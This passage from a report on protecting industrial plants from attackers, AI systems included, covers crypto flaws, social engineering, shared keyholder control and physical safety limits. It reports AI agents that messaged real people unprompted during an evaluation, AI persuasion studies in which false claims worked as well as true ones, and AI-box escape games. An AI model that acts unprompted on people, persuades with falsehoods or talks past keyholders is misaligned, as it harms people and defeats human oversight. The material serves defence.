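which reveals the next internal number and every "random" number after it. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a weakness in the standard, and NIST withdrew Dual EC in 2014.

Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, had used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own Q. In 2012 an intruder changed that Q in Juniper's source code, and the company did not disclose the change until December 2015. Anyone who knew the matching d could have read Juniper's customers' encrypted traffic. The firewalls protected links between sites, and owners of vital systems are now advised to use dedicated devices for that job. Those devices also depend on unpredictable random numbers and on their maker's own security.

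A secret design can hide a weakness for decades. Police forces use TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s, and so do ports, railways, pipelines and power companies, some of which send commands to equipment over it. Its standards body kept the ciphers confidential. In 2023 researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue, who had reverse-engineered a TETRA radio's software, reported that TEA1, the cipher sold for commercial use, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting anything. That leaves only 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. An attacker could then listen in and, where operators relied on TEA1 alone, send their own commands. Customers who believed they had 80-bit protection had no way to check. The standards body attributed the short key to the export rules of the time.

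Heartbleed was a coding error in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the internet uses for TLS, and not a weakness in a cipher. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still there by sending it a short piece of text and stating the text's length. The other computer then sent the text back. From 2012, OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one letter, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the other computer's memory, sometimes including passwords or the server's secret key. Researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014, when about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. Siemens also had to fix several industrial products, including a PLC.

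AI has become very good at finding this kind of mistake. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws, all of which the security company AISLE had found with an AI system. The most serious could crash a program that opened a specially made encrypted message, and might have let an attacker run code. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found exploitable flaws in several other widely used cryptographic libraries. These were programming errors, and the algorithms themselves were sound. Unlike the results on HAWK and AES, these findings affect deployed systems directly. An ordinary software update can fix the flaws, but a plant may take months to install it.

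Formally verified code is a more lasting solution. Developers specify exactly what a program should do, then produce a computer-checked mathematical proof that it does so for every possible input. A proof that a program never reads beyond the data it received would have ruled out Heartbleed. Firefox and Chrome have used verified code for some of their cryptography for years. The method has been expensive because experts had to write the proofs, but AI models can now do much of that work, so a vendor could reasonably verify the whole of a small encryption device.

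The proof covers only the written specification. Green notes that such proofs depend heavily on how people state the theorem, and that experts often have to check the statement. Verified code can still run on a faulty chip or use a stolen key. Verification also can't fix a bad design, since a verified version of TEA1 would still reduce its key to 32 bits, as specified.

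## Getting in through people, and shared control as a defence

Air gaps, diodes and ciphers all leave some people with access, because a plant can't run without operators, engineers and contractors. An attacker can trick, bribe or threaten one of them instead of attacking the equipment. The usual defence is shared control, which requires several people to act together before anything sensitive can happen. It works well if the attacker has to trick, bribe or threaten each person separately, but much less well if one trick or threat can reach them all.

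### How attackers use people

Someone who is deceived believes that a request is genuine. Someone who is bribed or coerced knows that it isn't, but wants the money or fears the threat. A disgruntled insider attacks their employer out of anger, with no outsider involved. An infiltrator joins an organisation to betray it later, and does good work until then. Training may help people spot deception, but it won't dissuade a disgruntled insider.

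Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about $25 million to fraud in early 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam until the finance chief and several colleagues appeared to join a video call. Fraudsters had faked all of them with AI. The employee then made 15 transfers to the fraudsters' accounts. Logins and access controls did not stop the payments, because an authorised person made them.

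Attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance by combining deception with malicious software. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own report. In June 2026 an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the chief executive of a company that didn't exist, this engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware.

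On October 20 the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they worked from one developer's computer with the other's stolen credentials, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). They ran a script against the service that signs Binance's transfers and took 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The attackers did not need to forge the digital signatures that protect cryptocurrency, because they could use Binance's own signing service.

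In May 2025 Coinbase, another exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support workers outside the United States, who copied personal data on about 69,000 customers. Encrypting the data would not have helped, because support staff need to read it.

In December 2004 an armed gang stole £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast. They went to the homes of two bank officials, took their families hostage, and made both officials go to work as usual and help empty the vault. The vault's locks gave no protection because the officials were entitled to open it.

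The best-known disgruntled insider attacked the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. Vitek Boden had worked for the company that installed the system's radio-controlled equipment, then left and failed to get a job with the council. CyOTE's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2025), a report from a US government programme, dates the faults in the system from late January to April 23, 2000. Boden used a laptop and a radio to send commands to the pumping stations as the council's own control computers would. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* adds that Boden at one point locked an investigator out of the network.

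Keeping the sewage system off the internet gave no protection, since the commands arrived over its own radio network. Authentication might have stopped them, but only if the council had changed the keys when Boden left. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, call the incident a targeted attack by a knowledgeable person. Boden was no longer formally an insider by then, but he still had an insider's knowledge and equipment.

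The newcomer in the XZ Utils case spent more than two years gaining trust before planting a hidden way in. XZ Utils is a free compression program that most versions of Linux include, and its maintainer looked after it unpaid and almost alone. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the maintainer was too slow and should share the work. Jia Tan became a joint maintainer and in February 2024 released a version that would have let whoever held a particular secret key run commands on many Linux servers through their secure-login program.

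Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached only test versions and a few frequently updated versions of Linux. Signatures on software updates did not stop it, because Jia Tan was authorised to sign the releases. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name.

### Phishing trials

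AI could make several of these approaches cheaper, and may sometimes use them without a human suggesting it. In a UK cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, some AI agents messaged real people without being told to, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Researchers can't ethically test bribery or threats, so nearly all the measurements concern deception and persuasion.

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get someone to click a harmful link, open a file or enter a password. In spear phishing the attacker tailors the message to one person, which used to take too long on a large scale. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails, 54% for emails tailored by human experts, 54% for emails tailored entirely by AI, and 56% for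 emails tailored by AI with some human help. With about 25 people in each group, one click changes a group's rate by about four percentage points, so the trial was too small to show whether the AI was slightly better or worse than the experts.

A much larger trial found that AI was clearly worse than a person at personalized phishing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university. A program searched the web for each employee's email address. AI models then drafted a short profile of the employee, chose a believable sender from a list and wrote the email. A security researcher did the same job by hand for 100 randomly chosen employees, with five minutes per person for research and two for writing.

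| Emails in the university trial | Recipients | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same email to everyone, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Same email to everyone, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

At seven minutes per email, the researcher would have needed about 386 hours to write to all 3,310 people in the AI group. The AI emails cost about three cents each and produced 330 clicks. An attacker who needs just one employee to click would therefore use AI, but one who wants a particular control engineer might still do better to write the email by hand, at least compared with using the models in this trial.

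Those models were freely available and ran on the researchers' own computers, so a stronger model might close the gap. The university had also told staff to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered the click rates, but it let the emails past its spam filter. AI can also help filter phishing emails. When Heiding and colleagues gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it classified 97.25% correctly and flagged no genuine email as phishing.

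Attackers can also try more than once. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. An average email got a click from 5.7% of the people who received it, but 32% of employees clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click, the eight emails would have caught

1 − (1 − 0.0567)⁸ ≈ 0.37,

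or 37%. The real figure was lower because some people clicked repeatedly while others never did. A keyholder's chance of yielding therefore depends on who the person is and how long the attacker keeps trying.

A short warning at the top of a suspicious email cut clicks by almost two-thirds. Half the employees got a common form of training, a page of advice shown after they fell for an email, and as a group they clicked more often than the other half. Lain and colleagues suspect the page gave people a false sense of security, since 43% of those who remembered it said it had made them feel safe.

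### Persuasion in conversation

An attacker in conversation with a keyholder may be able to persuade them to do things that a single email could not. Until recently it was unclear whether AI was better at this than people. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), 900 people debated online with a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human in 64.4% of comparisons, excluding ties. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and humans.

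*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots moved opinions by 0.203 points on its scale, compared with 0.135 for human advocates. The humans appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds while the chatbots held a conversation, so the format could explain the difference.

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main ones, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Random members of the public moved opinions 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about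 eight hours of paid research. AI moved opinions by about 14 points.

The debaters then practised for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at each moment in their earlier conversations. They improved to 9.7 points, but the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than AI.

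AI lost its lead over coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues made its replies shorter and slower. It normally replied at once with almost 300 words. When it was limited to about 55 words and took about 92 seconds to reply, it did no better than the debaters. The number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and this number closely predicted how persuasive it was. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and listeners could rarely tell them apart.

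At six characters a word and eight bits a character, 55 words in 92 seconds is about 29 bits a second. Capping data flow at that rate would remove AI's advantage over the best human persuaders, but an attacker could still argue as well as they do.

In the last experiment, AI competed with professional fundraisers to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That fading would do little to protect a plant, because an attacker needs to persuade a keyholder only once.

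These experiments are good evidence that AI persuades people by text better than expert humans do, but they don't measure how likely a plant engineer is to break a rule. The participants were paid volunteers who risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and at most £1 by giving to charity. An engineer who hands over a key risks prison and other people's lives. The participants were also talking to strangers, whereas a real attacker might pose as a colleague.

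### Yudkowsky's AI-box games

The idea that a superintelligence could talk its way past any guard owes a lot to some games that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, played from 2002. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer with only a text connection. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk with him for at least two hours and would win money for not letting the AI out. The first two gatekeepers, who stood to win $10 and $20, both let it out.

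In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, played after people had begun offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, bringing his total to three wins in five games. The rules forbade both players from revealing anything except the outcome, and the players have published no transcripts. Yudkowsky said only that there was no special trick.

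These games are part of the subject's history, but they are weak evidence of how well a real guard would resist persuasion. There were only five, and every gatekeeper knew that no AI would actually escape. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games do show that some people who were sure they couldn't be persuaded were wrong. The published rules also gave a single gatekeeper sole power to decide. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee whose members would all have to agree, but left that to others.

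### Two-person rules and split secrets

The simplest form of shared control is the two-person rule. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden copied its files. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also recommend shared control against an AI that tries to work through people.

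The equipment has to enforce the two-person rule, because a procedure in which two engineers sign a form does not stop an intruder who controls one workstation. The PLC, or a device in front of it, would have to require valid authentication from two people.

For a secret such as a cryptographic key, mathematics can do the enforcing. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a secret among several people so that a chosen number of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing. The simplest version needs two people and uses a straight line. The secret S is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, the slope a is a random number, and person x gets the share

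f(x) = S + ax (mod p),

where p is a prime number larger than the secret. Take p = 11, S = 7 and a = 3. Person 1 gets 10. Person 2 gets the remainder when 13 is divided by 11, which is 2. Together they can work out the slope, since 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 when counting in remainders of 11. Subtracting the slope from person 1's share gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret.

Person 1 alone knows that S + a leaves a remainder of 10. Every possible S from 0 to 10 fits exactly one slope, and all slopes are equally likely, so the share gives no clue to the secret. As with a one-time pad, more computing power doesn't help. To require three people, the scheme adds a random curve to the line:

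f(x) = S + ax + bx² (mod p).

Three points fix such a curve, while two leave every value of S equally possible.

Shamir's scheme protects a key only while its shares are kept apart. When the holders combine them on a computer, whoever controls that computer gets the whole key and can use it without the holders. Threshold signatures, a newer method, let each holder compute part of a signature without revealing a share, so the full key never exists in one place.

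### How much extra keyholders help

Suppose that an attacker has a 0.2 chance of getting any one keyholder to yield. The number is only for illustration, since no experiment has measured it. If four keyholders must all act, and each decides independently, the attacker's chance is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

or about one in 600. This is very good protection for one site. But an AI attacker could run many copies of itself and try many sites at once. Across 1,000 such sites, the chance that at least one falls is

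1 − (1 − 0.0016)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80.

For the 88 sites in the most critical class on the American list, it would be about 0.13.

The protection also weakens quickly as the attacker becomes more persuasive. If each keyholder yields with probability 0.5, all four yield with probability 0.06, but if each yields with probability 0.9, that rises to 0.66. We therefore can't rely on shared control against a superintelligence unless we have some reason to think the superintelligence would often fail to persuade people.

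Owners rarely require every keyholder to take part, because one may be ill or asleep when the owner needs the key. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, needs only three of the seven keyholders at either of its two sites to help operate the main key for the internet's naming system. Spare keyholders also give an attacker more people to try. The table assumes that the attacker approaches every keyholder, each yields with probability 0.2, and the owner can reach each one with probability 0.9.

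| Keyholders needed | Attacker gets enough of them | Owner can reach enough of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.008 | 0.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.0016 | 0.66 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.15 | 0.9998 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.005 | 0.97 |

Requiring three of seven keyholders is hardly safer than relying on one, although it sounds much stricter. Requiring five of seven is much better in this example. It lets the attacker through less often than requiring three of three, and it locks the owner out less often.

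### Keyholders who fail together

All these figures assume that one keyholder's failure makes the next one's no more likely. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of some common cause that defeats all four, such as a forged order they all believe or malware on a program they all use. The attacker's chance at a single site becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.05,

more than 30 times higher than before. A fifth keyholder would barely change it. Cutting the chance of a common cause from 5% to 1% would bring it down to about 0.012, so the owner's money is better spent on making the keyholders less alike.

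The cryptocurrency industry relies heavily on shared control and its losses are public, and its thefts show that common causes are a real problem. In March 2022 thieves took about $600 million from Ronin, a network built for an online game. A transfer needed five of nine keys. One company held four of them, and the thieves got the fifth through a permission that another organisation had given the company months earlier and never withdrawn. The attack reportedly began with a fake job offer to one of the company's engineers. If the keys had been held by nine independent people who each yielded with probability 0.2, the thieves would have had about a 2% chance of getting five.

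The keyholders at Bybit, an exchange that lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025, were separate people who each checked the transfer, but they all used the same web software. Attackers had altered the software to show a routine payment, and the keyholders signed a different one. At Binance the attackers controlled the computers of two wallet developers, so a rule that both had to approve a transfer might not have stopped them. The Belfast gang coerced two bank officials by taking both families hostage on the same night.

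People can also fail together without an attacker. In August 2007 an American bomber crew mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several teams were supposed to check the missiles before take-off but did not do so properly, and nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours. People who know that colleagues will check the same thing may look less carefully, so a second check adds less protection than the first.

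An owner can reduce these risks by choosing keyholders who work for different managers, live in different places and check requests on different equipment. Keeping their names private also helps. The attackers benefited from the first Binance intrusion even though the company caught it, because they learned whom to approach next.

### Whether people report an approach

Shared control is a stronger defence if keyholders who refuse an attacker also report the attempt. When any three of seven keyholders are enough, an attacker can still succeed after four refusals, as long as nobody reports them. Suppose the attacker tries the keyholders one at a time and has to stop at the first report. The probability of success is 0.15 if no one who refuses reports it, 0.03 if half of them do, and 0.008 if all of them do. The last figure is the same as when all three of three keyholders are needed.

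In 2020 a Russian man offered an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada $1 million to put malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and agents arrested the man before he could do any harm. Reporting worked as it ought to in this case, but some of the Coinbase support workers who were offered money took it.

Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Staff who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the fake phishing emails they received, while those who mainly used one specialised program, such as a sales system, reported 7.6%. At these rates, if an attacker sent a phishing email to four keyholders, the chance that at least one would report it would be 63% for the office staff and 27% for the others. Plant operators may be closer to the second group, though the company in the trial was not a utility. Of the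 people who fell for an email, only 6% reported it straight away.

Pressing a button is also much easier than reporting a bribe or a colleague to an employer. In January 2014 the US Air Force revealed that missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests, and that others had known and kept quiet. The Air Force eventually implicated about 90 officers. They worked in pairs under one of the strictest two-person rules in the world, which depends on each officer being willing to stop the other.

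Reports also take time to arrive. In Lain and colleagues' trial, about 10% of the reports came within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. An AI attacker could contact all seven keyholders in the same minute, and the Binance thieves emptied the first wallets in four minutes. A compulsory wait between the last approval and the action would allow time for a report, and would cause little trouble for planned work such as changing a PLC's program.

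A plant can make an exception for emergencies by letting one person shut equipment down but requiring two to restart it, raise an alarm limit or switch off a safety function. An attacker who wins over one operator could still stop the service, but would find it harder to damage the machinery. A small water utility may have only one person on duty at night, so the second approval would have to come by phone. The operator should call a number from a printed list and never rely on an incoming call, because the fraudsters who robbed Arup faked both faces and voices.

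## Limiting the damage once an attacker is inside

Air gaps, diodes, ciphers and shared control are all meant to stop a harmful command from reaching the machinery, and each sometimes fails. Engineers can also build the machinery so that the worst commands do little harm. For example, because software cannot change the steel spring that holds a relief valve shut, the valve opens at the same pressure even when an attacker controls the PLC.

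Steffenson argues for designing the most critical systems this way as AI speeds up attacks. The aim is to keep the damage within known limits, however sophisticated the attack, without disconnecting everything.

### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory has developed a detailed method for limiting the damage an intruder can do, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). It starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker "can and will" get into the network. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell owners to assume also that the attacker already has every password and physical access to the site, understands the process, and can afford the same equipment to practise on. If a plant can withstand that attacker, it matters much less whether a real one is a person or an AI.

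The method has four steps. In the first, engineers and security staff list the events that would stop the organisation from delivering its essential service, and drop any that nobody could cause through a computer. They then score the rest. For a power company, Freeman and colleagues suggest

score = 3A + 3D + 3B + 2I + 2S + C,

where A is the size of the area affected, D the length of the outage, B how widely the attack spreads through the company's systems, I the difficulty of trusting those systems afterwards, S the danger to people and C the cost. Each gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, so the highest possible score is 70.

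Their example is a real accident. A new power plant lost its electricity supply and with it the control system. Neither of the pumps that should have kept the steam turbine oiled started, and the turbine ran down without oil. Repairs cost $12 million and the plant lost $30 million in income. The team gave it 1 point for area, 5 for duration, 3 for spread, 3 for trust, 1 for safety and 3 for cost:

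3 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 3 = 38,

or 54% of the maximum.

The score leaves out how likely an attack is, which is sensible when the attacker may be an AI, because nobody has the records to estimate a probability. The weights need more care, because an event that killed several people without interrupting the power supply would get only 10 of the 70 points for safety, and might fall below the cut-off for further study. Owners can change the weights, and owners of chemical works certainly should.

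In the second step, the team traces what each of the worst events depends on. It starts with the equipment that would have to fail and works back through controllers, networks, maintenance procedures, suppliers and staff. An attacker would want to steal the resulting file, so the team has to decide how to protect it before collecting anything. Even a job advertisement asking for experience with Siemens controllers reveals what equipment the site probably uses.

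The third step is to plan the attack as the attacker would. The team works out which devices the attacker has to control, how to reach them and what information the attack requires. The routes include networks, bribed employees and tampered deliveries. There may be too many routes to list, but most pass through the same few points, so the team concentrates its defences there.

The fourth step is to remove the digital path to the event. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a PLC that controls the pump filling a storage tank. If an overflow would be a disaster, the owner can fit a separate float switch that cuts the pump's power when the liquid rises too high, so an attacker can't make the tank overflow by computer alone. If no such change is possible, the team relies on detecting the attack, containing it and recovering quickly.

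The switch has to cut the power directly. Taum Sauk's backup probes were also separate sensors, but they relied on a program to stop the pumps, and a change to that program made them useless.

There seems to be no published comparison of plants that use this method with plants that don't. The case for it rests on the physics of particular devices and a few well-documented attacks.

### A pump that cannot burst its pipe

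Suppose a pump feeds a pipe that can safely hold 10 bar, about ten times the pressure of the atmosphere. At its normal speed of 1,500 turns a minute, the pump can produce at most 6 bar, even with the outlet shut. An electronic drive sets the speed on instructions from a PLC. Pressure rises with the square of the speed, so if an attacker shut the outlet and ran the pump at 2,100 turns a minute, the pressure would reach

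6 × (2,100 / 1,500)² ≈ 11.8 bar.

A speed limit in the drive's software is weak protection, because an attacker who controls the drive may be able to change it. The security researcher Reid Wightman, cited by Freeman and colleagues, found that many drives let software rewrite the setting that keeps a motor away from speeds at which it vibrates dangerously.

A relief valve doesn't have this weakness. A spring holds a disc against an opening in the pipe, and the water pushes the disc the other way. The valve opens when the pressure exceeds

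p = F / A,

where F is the force of the spring and A the area of the disc. With a force of 1,800 newtons and an area of 0.002 square metres, the valve opens at 900,000 pascals, or 9 bar.

The valve must also be large enough. If the pump can push 100 litres a second into the pipe and the valve lets out only 60, the pressure keeps rising. The engineer therefore has to size the valve for the most the pump could deliver, not the most the control program allows.

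Valves also stick. For a valve with a 1% chance of sticking each year, the chance that it is stuck on any given day averages about 0.5% if staff test it once a year and about 5% if they test it every ten years. An attacker on the network can't raise these chances, except perhaps by falsifying the maintenance schedule.

The owner could instead remove the electronic drive and connect the motor directly to the mains. The grid frequency and the motor's winding would then limit the speed to about 1,500 turns a minute, and the pump couldn't exceed 6 bar whatever instructions the PLC sent. But the pump would use more electricity, because it could no longer slow down when demand is low. Where most of the pump's work goes into overcoming friction in the pipe, the power it needs rises with the cube of its speed, so a pump that a drive has slowed to 80% speed on a quiet night uses about 0.8³, or 51%,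 of its full power.

Neither change protects the pipe if a valve further along slams shut. Stopping a moving column of water raises the pressure by

Δp = ρcΔv,

where ρ is the density of water, c the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δv the change in the water's speed. With a wave speed of 1,200 metres a second, water that stops suddenly from 2 metres a second adds 1,000 × 1,200 × 2 = 2,400,000 pascals, or 24 bar. A relief valve beside the pump may be too far away or too slow to help. Gears that make the outlet valve take a minute to close would help, but only if the engineer had thought of this route as well.

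Turbines also have a mechanical limit, traditionally an overspeed trip in which a spring holds a small weight inside the turning shaft. The outward force on the weight grows with the square of the speed, so at 110% of normal speed it is 21% higher. The weight then overcomes the spring and knocks open a latch, which shuts off the steam. Many newer turbines use electronic trips, partly because staff can test them without running the turbine too fast. An owner who switches to an electronic trip should check that it doesn't share a network with the controls.

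| Device | Harm it limits | Harm it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Too much pressure from a pump | Sudden surges elsewhere in the pipe |
| Mechanical overspeed trip | A turbine flying apart | Damage at normal speed |
| Float switch | An overflowing tank | An empty tank |
| Slow gears on a valve | Pressure surges when it closes | A valve left shut |
| Small tank for treatment chemicals | The total size of an overdose | Too little disinfectant |

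### Aurora, Ukraine and Triton

In March 2007, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator in a test called Aurora. Researchers changed the program of a protective relay, a digital device meant to disconnect equipment when something goes wrong. The relay then opened the breaker between the generator and the grid and closed it again a fraction of a second later. With no load, the generator sped up and fell out of step with the grid by an angle of

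θ = 360° × Δf × t,

where Δf is the average difference in frequency and t the time apart. At an average of 61 hertz against the grid's 60, a quarter of a second puts the generator 90 degrees out of step. When the breaker closed, the grid wrenched the rotor back into line. After several repetitions parts had broken off and the generator was smoking.

An overspeed trip would not have helped, because the sudden twist caused the damage, not the speed. A separate relay that can't be reached from the network does help, by keeping the breaker open until the generator is back in step with the grid. Aurora was a test of a single machine by people with full access to it, so it doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same. But it did show that code alone could destroy heavy machinery, three years before anyone discovered Stuxnet.

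The first blackout that hackers are known to have caused hit western and central Ukraine on December 23, 2015. The attackers had broken into the networks of three regional power companies months earlier through phishing emails. They used the companies' own control software to open breakers at dozens of substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. They also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that linked the substations to the control centres, so that operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The control centres took months to recover fully.

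A mechanical limit could not have prevented this blackout, because operators have to be able to open breakers. The blackout was short because the breakers were undamaged and people knew how to work them. Freeman and colleagues report that another Ukrainian power company had noticed an intruder in its office network months before and taken action, which may have made it too much trouble to attack.

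In 2016, hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik of Dragos argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective relays, so that equipment would be unprotected when staff hurried to restore power by hand. That part of the attack failed. If Slowik is right, the attackers had learned from the 2015 attack that staff would restore power manually, and they planned to use that recovery to damage equipment.

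Triton, found in 2017, was malware that targeted the separate safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers reached a computer used to program the safety controllers and loaded their own code into them. A physical key on each controller could have blocked the change, but someone had left the keys in the position that allows programming. The controllers detected a fault and shut down parts of the plant in June and again in August, and investigators found the malware after the second shutdown.

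Nobody was hurt, and the attackers' final aim is unknown. They may have wanted to cause an explosion, since disabling a safety system has few other uses. Triton shows that a digital safety system can be attacked like any other computer, however carefully its designers separated its job from the control system's. The malware could not have reached a spring-loaded relief valve on the same equipment.

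### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers targeted at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity response team, compares the attacks to arson. The infrastructure used in the attacks overlaps heavily with that of a group known as Dragonfly or Berserk Bear, which the US government links to Russia's security service, the FSB.

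At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that let grid operators monitor and manage the sites remotely. Many of the controllers still had their default passwords. The operators lost contact with the farms, which kept producing electricity because they didn't need the link to run. This was partly luck, since CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. At the large heating plant, security software blocked the program meant to erase its computers.

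The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how they entered through a private mobile network where a configuration mistake let any device contact any other. After a week of exploring, they put the plant's PLCs into "stop" mode and set a password to keep the operators out, according to SecurityWeek. The steam turbine and the water-treatment system shut down.

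The attack began at about 7 a.m. The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant Controls via Private Cellular Network* (2026) reports that recovery started about half an hour later, while the intruders were still in the network, and that no customer lost heat or electricity. Staff reset the locked PLCs to their factory settings. This normally erases the control program too, so it is a quick remedy only if the plant keeps a clean copy to load.

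### Running by hand

The Ukrainian and Polish plants recovered quickly because staff could act without the usual controls, but many other plants may be less able to. In its 2026 industrial security survey, SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely by hand, without the central control system, for more than 48 hours. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know. The remaining 11% presumably said no.

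Among those who gave a definite answer, a quarter thought they could meet the 48-hour standard. These are opinions, not test results, so some plants whose staff answered "don't know" might manage well, and some that claimed full capability may never have tried. An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual way. The two figures don't show that readiness has fallen sharply, because a plan for reduced running during one shift could count towards the 56% without meeting the 48-hour standard.

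Security executives are more confident than the practitioners. In a separate, smaller survey, all the executives expected production to continue if attackers took over the office IT completely, and 62% expected to do so by running on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the practitioners were asked a different question. A plant can lose its office network and still have its central control system. Even so, only 58% of the executives' organisations made attack exercises mandatory for plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to run the plant by hand.

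Manual skill is also concentrated in a few people. Sixty-eight percent of the practitioners said that losing one or two key employees would delay the response to an attack or put it at severe risk. As plants automate, fewer new staff learn to run the process by hand, and the equipment for doing so may disappear too. After the 2015 blackout, Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that many American power systems lacked the kind of manual backup the Ukrainians used.

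Recovery estimates are similarly uncertain. Hinton reports that 27% of the practitioners believed they could restore their most critical site within a day, rising to 46% at organisations that test their plans every year and include control systems in their general disaster plans. In another study that Hinton cites, actual recoveries took about twice as long as planned. SANS found in 2025 that almost one incident in five took more than a month to fix.

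A plant that has to rebuild its controls needs clean copies of its programs and settings, stored where an intruder can't alter them. Software licences and contracts may also prevent it from working in isolation. Some industrial software, for example, has to contact its maker's server to check a licence. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that CISA has asked vendors to identify licences and contracts that would cause this problem.

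### An attack on many sectors at once

The Ukrainian crews could drive to their substations because most of the country was working normally. They had fuel and phones, and the national transmission grid still had power to deliver. If N substations each take h hours to visit and restore, and a company has c crews, the work takes

T = Nh / c.

Ten crews spending an hour at each site would need three hours to cover 30 substations and two and a half days to cover 600. An attacker who finds one flaw in a widely used controller might disable all 600 at once. Freeman and colleagues warn that a power company that uses the same model of controller everywhere may not have enough staff to replace every damaged unit.

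Failures at gas companies can also cause failures at electricity companies, and vice versa. Gas-fired power stations need pipelines, and some pipelines need electricity to keep the gas moving. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, power cuts shut down gas equipment, which left power stations with even less fuel.

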